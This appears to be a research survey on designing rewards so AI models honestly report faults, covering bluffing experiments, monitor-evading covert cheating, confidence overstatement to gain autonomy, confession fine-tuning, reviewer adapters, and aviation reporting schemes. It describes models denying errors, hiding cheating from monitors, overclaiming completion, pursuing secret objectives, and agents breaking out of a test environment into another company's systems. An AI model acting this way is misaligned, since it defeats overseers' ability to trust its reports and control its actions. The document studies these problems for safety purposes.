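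But this rule rewards reports that nobody can refute. "There may be a problem with the data handling" names no file and no condition, so f is close to zero, and almost any defect found later will seem to confirm it. A model could attach that sentence to every job. A small penalty for every report, confirmed or not, would discourage this. If the penalty is 5 per cent of the reward, even an irrefutable report earns a net reward on average only when the fault is more than 18 per cent likely. This amounts to the original rule with a low penalty for unconfirmed reports, so that rule is workable as long as the penalty is small compared with the reward. Overseers should also reward only reports that are specific enough to test.

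### An experiment with unchecked answers

In the closest experimental test of this reasoning, *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked small language models whether a program had a bug. The answer "correct" earned a fixed reward without any check, so a model that bluffed by calling a faulty program correct was always rewarded. The answer "buggy" earned a reward only if the model also supplied an input that made the program fail. Bottman and Oblomkov ran similar experiments with logic puzzles, and with school maths problems where the safe answer was "I don't know".

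If a model's evidence works with probability p, honest reports should survive training when p times their reward is greater than the reward for the bluff, meaning the ratio of the first amount to the second is above 1. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model giving the honest answer on 20 per cent or less of the items where that answer was right. On the easier logic puzzles, every run with a ratio of 0.80 did.

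Just below 1, the simple rule failed. At 0.95 on the same puzzles, honest answers at first became much rarer in all four runs, then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent. The models had become better at producing evidence, which raised p until honest answers brought more reward than the alternative. A control condition rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's original success rate, so getting better at producing evidence brought no extra reward. In nine matched pairs of runs below 1, five of the models rewarded for working evidence kept answering honestly, while all nine rewarded at random stopped doing so.

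The derivation above treats v as fixed, but a system can raise v by supplying better evidence, provided it has not already stopped reporting. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest setting a high reward at the start of training and cutting it once the model has improved.

Setting the reward ratio too high caused false alarms. Before this training, the two code models recognised 80 and 74 per cent of correct programs as correct. These figures hardly changed at a ratio of 2, but fell to 45 and 52 per cent at a ratio of 3.

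Bottman and Oblomkov also examined ten models that had collapsed on the logic puzzles. A simple classifier, fitted to the activations before training, could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart very well afterward, so the models had kept the distinction but stopped reporting it. These were small models, and many conditions had only one or two runs at each ratio, so the exact thresholds matter less than the pattern.

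### Admitting an error

The same reasoning applies when people have seen an error and ask the system about it. For training to favor admission, the penalty for admitting the error has to be smaller than the penalty for an exposed denial multiplied by the chance of exposure. If overseers expose one false denial in five, the penalty for an exposed denial has to be more than five times the penalty for admitting. A developer who marks down every admitted failure and seldom checks claims of success is training the model to deny. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* found that agents admitted the gap in only 152 of 774 incomplete reviews. Such training would produce this result, but the study did not examine how developers had trained the models.

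Raising the penalty may just produce better-hidden errors. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models an agent that can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat covertly or report that a task is impossible. Suppose success earns 1 point, cheating loses 0.05 and hiding it loses another 0.05. If a monitor catches 80 per cent of open cheating and 10 per cent of covert cheating, and detection cancels the point for success, open cheating earns 0.15 on average and covert cheating earns 0.80. Honest work on an impossible task earns nothing, so training favours covert cheating.

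A reward for reporting that a task is impossible can compete with the incentive to cheat and conceal it. But if that reward is as large as the reward for success, the agent can also use the report to avoid work, so the developer has to check some of the reports. If honest effort lowers the agent's utility by 0.10, Hochberg's formula gives a checking rate of 22.5 per cent for these invented numbers. With less checking, the agent reports tasks it could probably have solved, and with more, it goes back to concealed cheating on tasks it is unsure about. However, the formula requires the developer to know how often the monitor misses concealed cheating, which the developer cannot learn from the monitor's flags.

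The timing of the reward also mattered. In Hochberg's simulations of a single network, honest reports often failed to replace concealed cheating when the reward was introduced together with the penalty, but nearly always did when reports were rewarded from the start of training.

The evidence that penalties cause concealment in real language models is mixed. Hochberg describes one experiment in which a model that lost reward whenever a monitor caught it cheating eventually went on cheating without revealing its intent. But Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which coding models lost reward when a deception detector reacted to their activations. Solutions that passed the visible test but often failed the hidden ones were less common under heavier penalties. They were a serious problem in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty and in 13 of 90 with the largest penalty. A low detector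 score was still poor evidence of good behaviour, since 75 of the 119 runs that ended with one had a gap of more than ten percentage points between the visible and hidden pass rates.

OpenAI has adopted parts of both approaches. In July 2026, its agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems while trying to score well on a benchmark. The benchmark included many tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI is now expanding its scoring to reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It also leaves the reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample, because penalising flagged samples could teach the model to avoid being flagged.

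### Scoring a probability

All these rules force a model to choose between reporting a fault and staying silent. Overseers could instead ask for the probability of a fault and score it so that the honest number has the best expected score. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines a strictly proper scoring rule as one whose expected score is highest only when the stated probability equals the true one. The best-known example is the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if there was a fault and 0 if there was none.

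If a model assigns a 70 per cent probability to a fault and reports that figure, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The expected penalty rises to 0.30 if it reports 100 per cent and to 0.25 if it reports 50 per cent. Overstating and understating the probability both raise the expected penalty, and the model can report a 5 per cent probability without claiming that the fault exists.

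Researchers have already trained models this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method in which a model answers a question and states its confidence. It scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between its stated confidence and that score. If the model is right with probability p and states p as its confidence, its expected reward is p², so answers that are more likely to be correct earn more on average.

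Some other proper rules lack this property. Under a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, a model with a 50 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could score zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

Scoring rules require somebody to find out whether the fault existed, which is hard in a dispute. If overseers score every unconfirmed report as "no fault", the model scores best by reporting pv, where p is the chance that the fault exists and v is the chance that overseers confirm a real fault. When v is 0.28, the model should report a certain fault as 28 per cent likely. An overseer who knew v could divide by it to recover p, but v differs from one kind of fault to another. A sounder method is to choose some reports at random, investigate them until the answer is clear, and score only those. This works if overseers do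 not drop the hard cases.

Developers sometimes train a model on another model's verdict instead of the actual outcome. For example, *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) describes a model that rates its own answers on five qualities and receives a higher reward when its ratings match an external judge's. This trains the model to predict the judge's ratings, including the mistaken ones, so an overseer can no longer treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation.

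The stated probability must also not bring the model any other benefit. Lovén and colleagues analyse agents that may act without asking permission if their stated confidence is high enough, and that get more reward for acting. Suppose an agent must state at least 90 per cent confidence to act, but its true confidence is 80 per cent. Overstating it raises the expected Brier penalty by only 0.1², or 0.01, so the agent should overstate whenever being allowed to act adds more than that to its expected reward. Lovén and colleagues prove that any approval rule that depends on the stated confidence breaks the scoring rule's guarantee that honest reporting is the best strategy. They also found the predicted overstatement in experiments on three families of open models.

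This is a problem for the protocol in the previous section, in which reporting a fault leads to restrictions. If training rewards the agent for finishing jobs, it also rewards the agent for avoiding reports that would stop those jobs. Having one system do the work and another report on it removes that incentive.

### Leaving reports out of the reward

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by rewarding only correct work, without rewarding or penalizing the model's reports. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, tested how this affects the reports. They trained a small model that already tended to admit failure on puzzles in which it had to combine four numbers to reach a target, and based the reward only on whether the solution worked.

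Over 20 repeats of the same training, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34 and 49 per cent, but the share of failures the model reported ranged from 26 to 90 per cent. Even changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which affected only tiny rounding errors, made the share of failures reported vary from 19 to 85 per cent. The average share reported fell only slightly, from 68 to 63 per cent. How often a trained model reported its failures therefore depended largely on chance, and a developer who tested one trained version would have learned little about the next.

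Penalizing drift from the original model on failed attempts roughly halved the spread in admission rates for the small model and cut it by two-thirds for a larger one. With the penalty, the small model solved fewer puzzles and the larger one solved slightly more. Some other model families did not show a large spread even without the penalty.

Feng and colleagues also found that rewarding reports directly can increase them, but only while the model still produces some. Training cannot reinforce an answer that never appears. A developer who has trained a model to stop reporting entirely may therefore be unable to restore the reports just by correcting the reward.

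### Teaching models to confess

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, took a more direct approach called self-report fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model answered correctly in half of them and gave a false answer in the other half. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

Li and colleagues next tested the model on four much longer tasks in which its instructions gave it a hidden objective and told it to keep it secret. In one, it had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, even though this cost far more. They scored the confessions with F1, which combines detection rate and precision into one number between 0 and 1. Ordinary GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective and scored 0. The retrained model scored 0.98 and falsely admitted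 to a hidden objective in at most 1 per cent of control cases. This low rate is reassuring because some ordinary models readily confess to traits they lack.

The model still pursued the objective it confessed to. Confessing also went against its instructions, and the retrained model was less obedient in general. It followed the developer's instruction over a conflicting one from the user 61 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent before retraining, so some of the apparent honesty may be disobedience. Li and colleagues also put the objectives in the instructions, and a model may be less able to describe an objective it acquired in training.

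In one variation, they chose questions so hard that GPT-4.1 got them wrong every time, usually with the same answer, which suggests that it believed the answer. Training the model to admit these errors mostly removed the effect on hidden objectives, while training it to stand by them restored much of the effect. If this holds more widely, training a model to accept verdicts it has no reason to believe will teach it to agree with its overseers rather than to report what it knows.

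Later work found a larger drawback. In 2026 Chaurasia, Tan and Li asked a model trained with the original recipe factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally answers correctly. It got 43 per cent wrong, against 9 per cent for ordinary GPT-4.1, presumably because the training had included so many false answers. Training on the model's own mistakes instead of supplied ones cut the errors to 11 per cent. But when the researchers instructed this version to defend an answer and conceal any mistake, it confessed to wrong answers only 5 percentage points more often than to right ones, compared with 48 points for a version trained on supplied mistakes.

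Most disputes are about an agent's own mistakes, so this result is disappointing. Varying how strongly the model held its natural mistakes made little difference, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that it believes them. All of these results come from one model, and mostly from a single training run of each version.

Split Personality Training avoids damaging the main model by training a separate adapter, the set of extra weights described earlier, to report honestly. The adapter is off while the model does its tasks, so training it cannot change how the model does them. To produce training examples, Dietz and colleagues had a model do the same tasks with a neutral prompt and with one designed to cause bad behaviour. A stronger model, which was shown the prompt behind each answer, then wrote the reviews that the adapter learned to imitate.

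In its main test, the adapter caught nearly all the bad answers with few false alarms. A version trained without examples related to the behaviour in that test did about equally well, so it had learned something more general than a list of offences. The adapter was poor at detecting invented statistics unless its training covered them, perhaps because a model that invents a figure may not represent it as false. An automated attacker that targeted the reviewer directly got it to approve harmful answers after about four attempts on average.

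It remains unclear how much Dietz and colleagues' main test shows about lying. *Did you lie?* surveys seven families of models that researchers altered to behave deceptively, and finds limited evidence that the models believe the opposite of what they say. Many of them are built on Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable at describing itself and is also the base model in Dietz and colleagues' test. But the adapter often named the specific invented biases that the altered model had learned to exploit, which an outside reader could not have guessed. Either way, the adapter stays separate from the main model only while the developer keeps the adapter's flags out of the main model's training. Once the flags affect the main model's reward, training rewards the main model for producing work that the adapter won't flag.

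### Protecting the person who reports

People respond to these incentives too, and aviation has tried to change them. In December 1974 an airliner hit a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same ridge after a similar misunderstanding about their approach. They reported it, but only their own airline learned of it. The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, has collected the reports through its Aviation Safety Reporting System and removed the names.

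The FAA does not use these reports to punish people unless they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, it will usually waive the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days, provided the violation was not deliberate and the person had committed no other in the previous five years. The finding still goes on the person's record.

People report more when they are protected. After Denmark passed a law in 2001 protecting people who reported aviation incidents, reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. The number of incidents had surely not risen sixtyfold, so nearly all of the increase must be incidents that controllers would previously have kept to themselves. Medicine has a similar problem, and Hochberg cites a 2000 review that estimated that 50 to 96 per cent of adverse events went unreported.

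Evidence that such schemes prevent accidents is weaker. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better aircraft, training and air traffic control all contributed. Voluntary reports also cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people stayed silent.

The main objection to immunity is that it weakens accountability. A careless pilot can file a report just to avoid a penalty, and a victim may reasonably feel that a confession should not cancel the penalty. The FAA addresses much of this by excluding deliberate violations and repeat offenders from immunity. Regulators can also still require retraining or repairs, which prevent future accidents more directly than a fine does.

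The equivalent abuse by an AI model would be to cheat, collect the reward and then confess for a bonus. To prevent this, honest work has to earn more reward than cheating and confessing, and cheating and confessing has to earn more than cheating and denying it. The developer can give a small reward for the confession and cancel the reward for the work the model cheated on. But an agent's confession should not excuse the company that runs it, because the company chose the agent's permissions and can pay for the damage.

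On its own, protection from punishment would probably increase reporting less in a model than it did among the Danish controllers. They already had reasons to report, such as professional pride and concern for passengers, and the law removed the threat that had discouraged them. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that when training neither rewards nor punishes a model's admissions, the model can end up making them at almost any rate.
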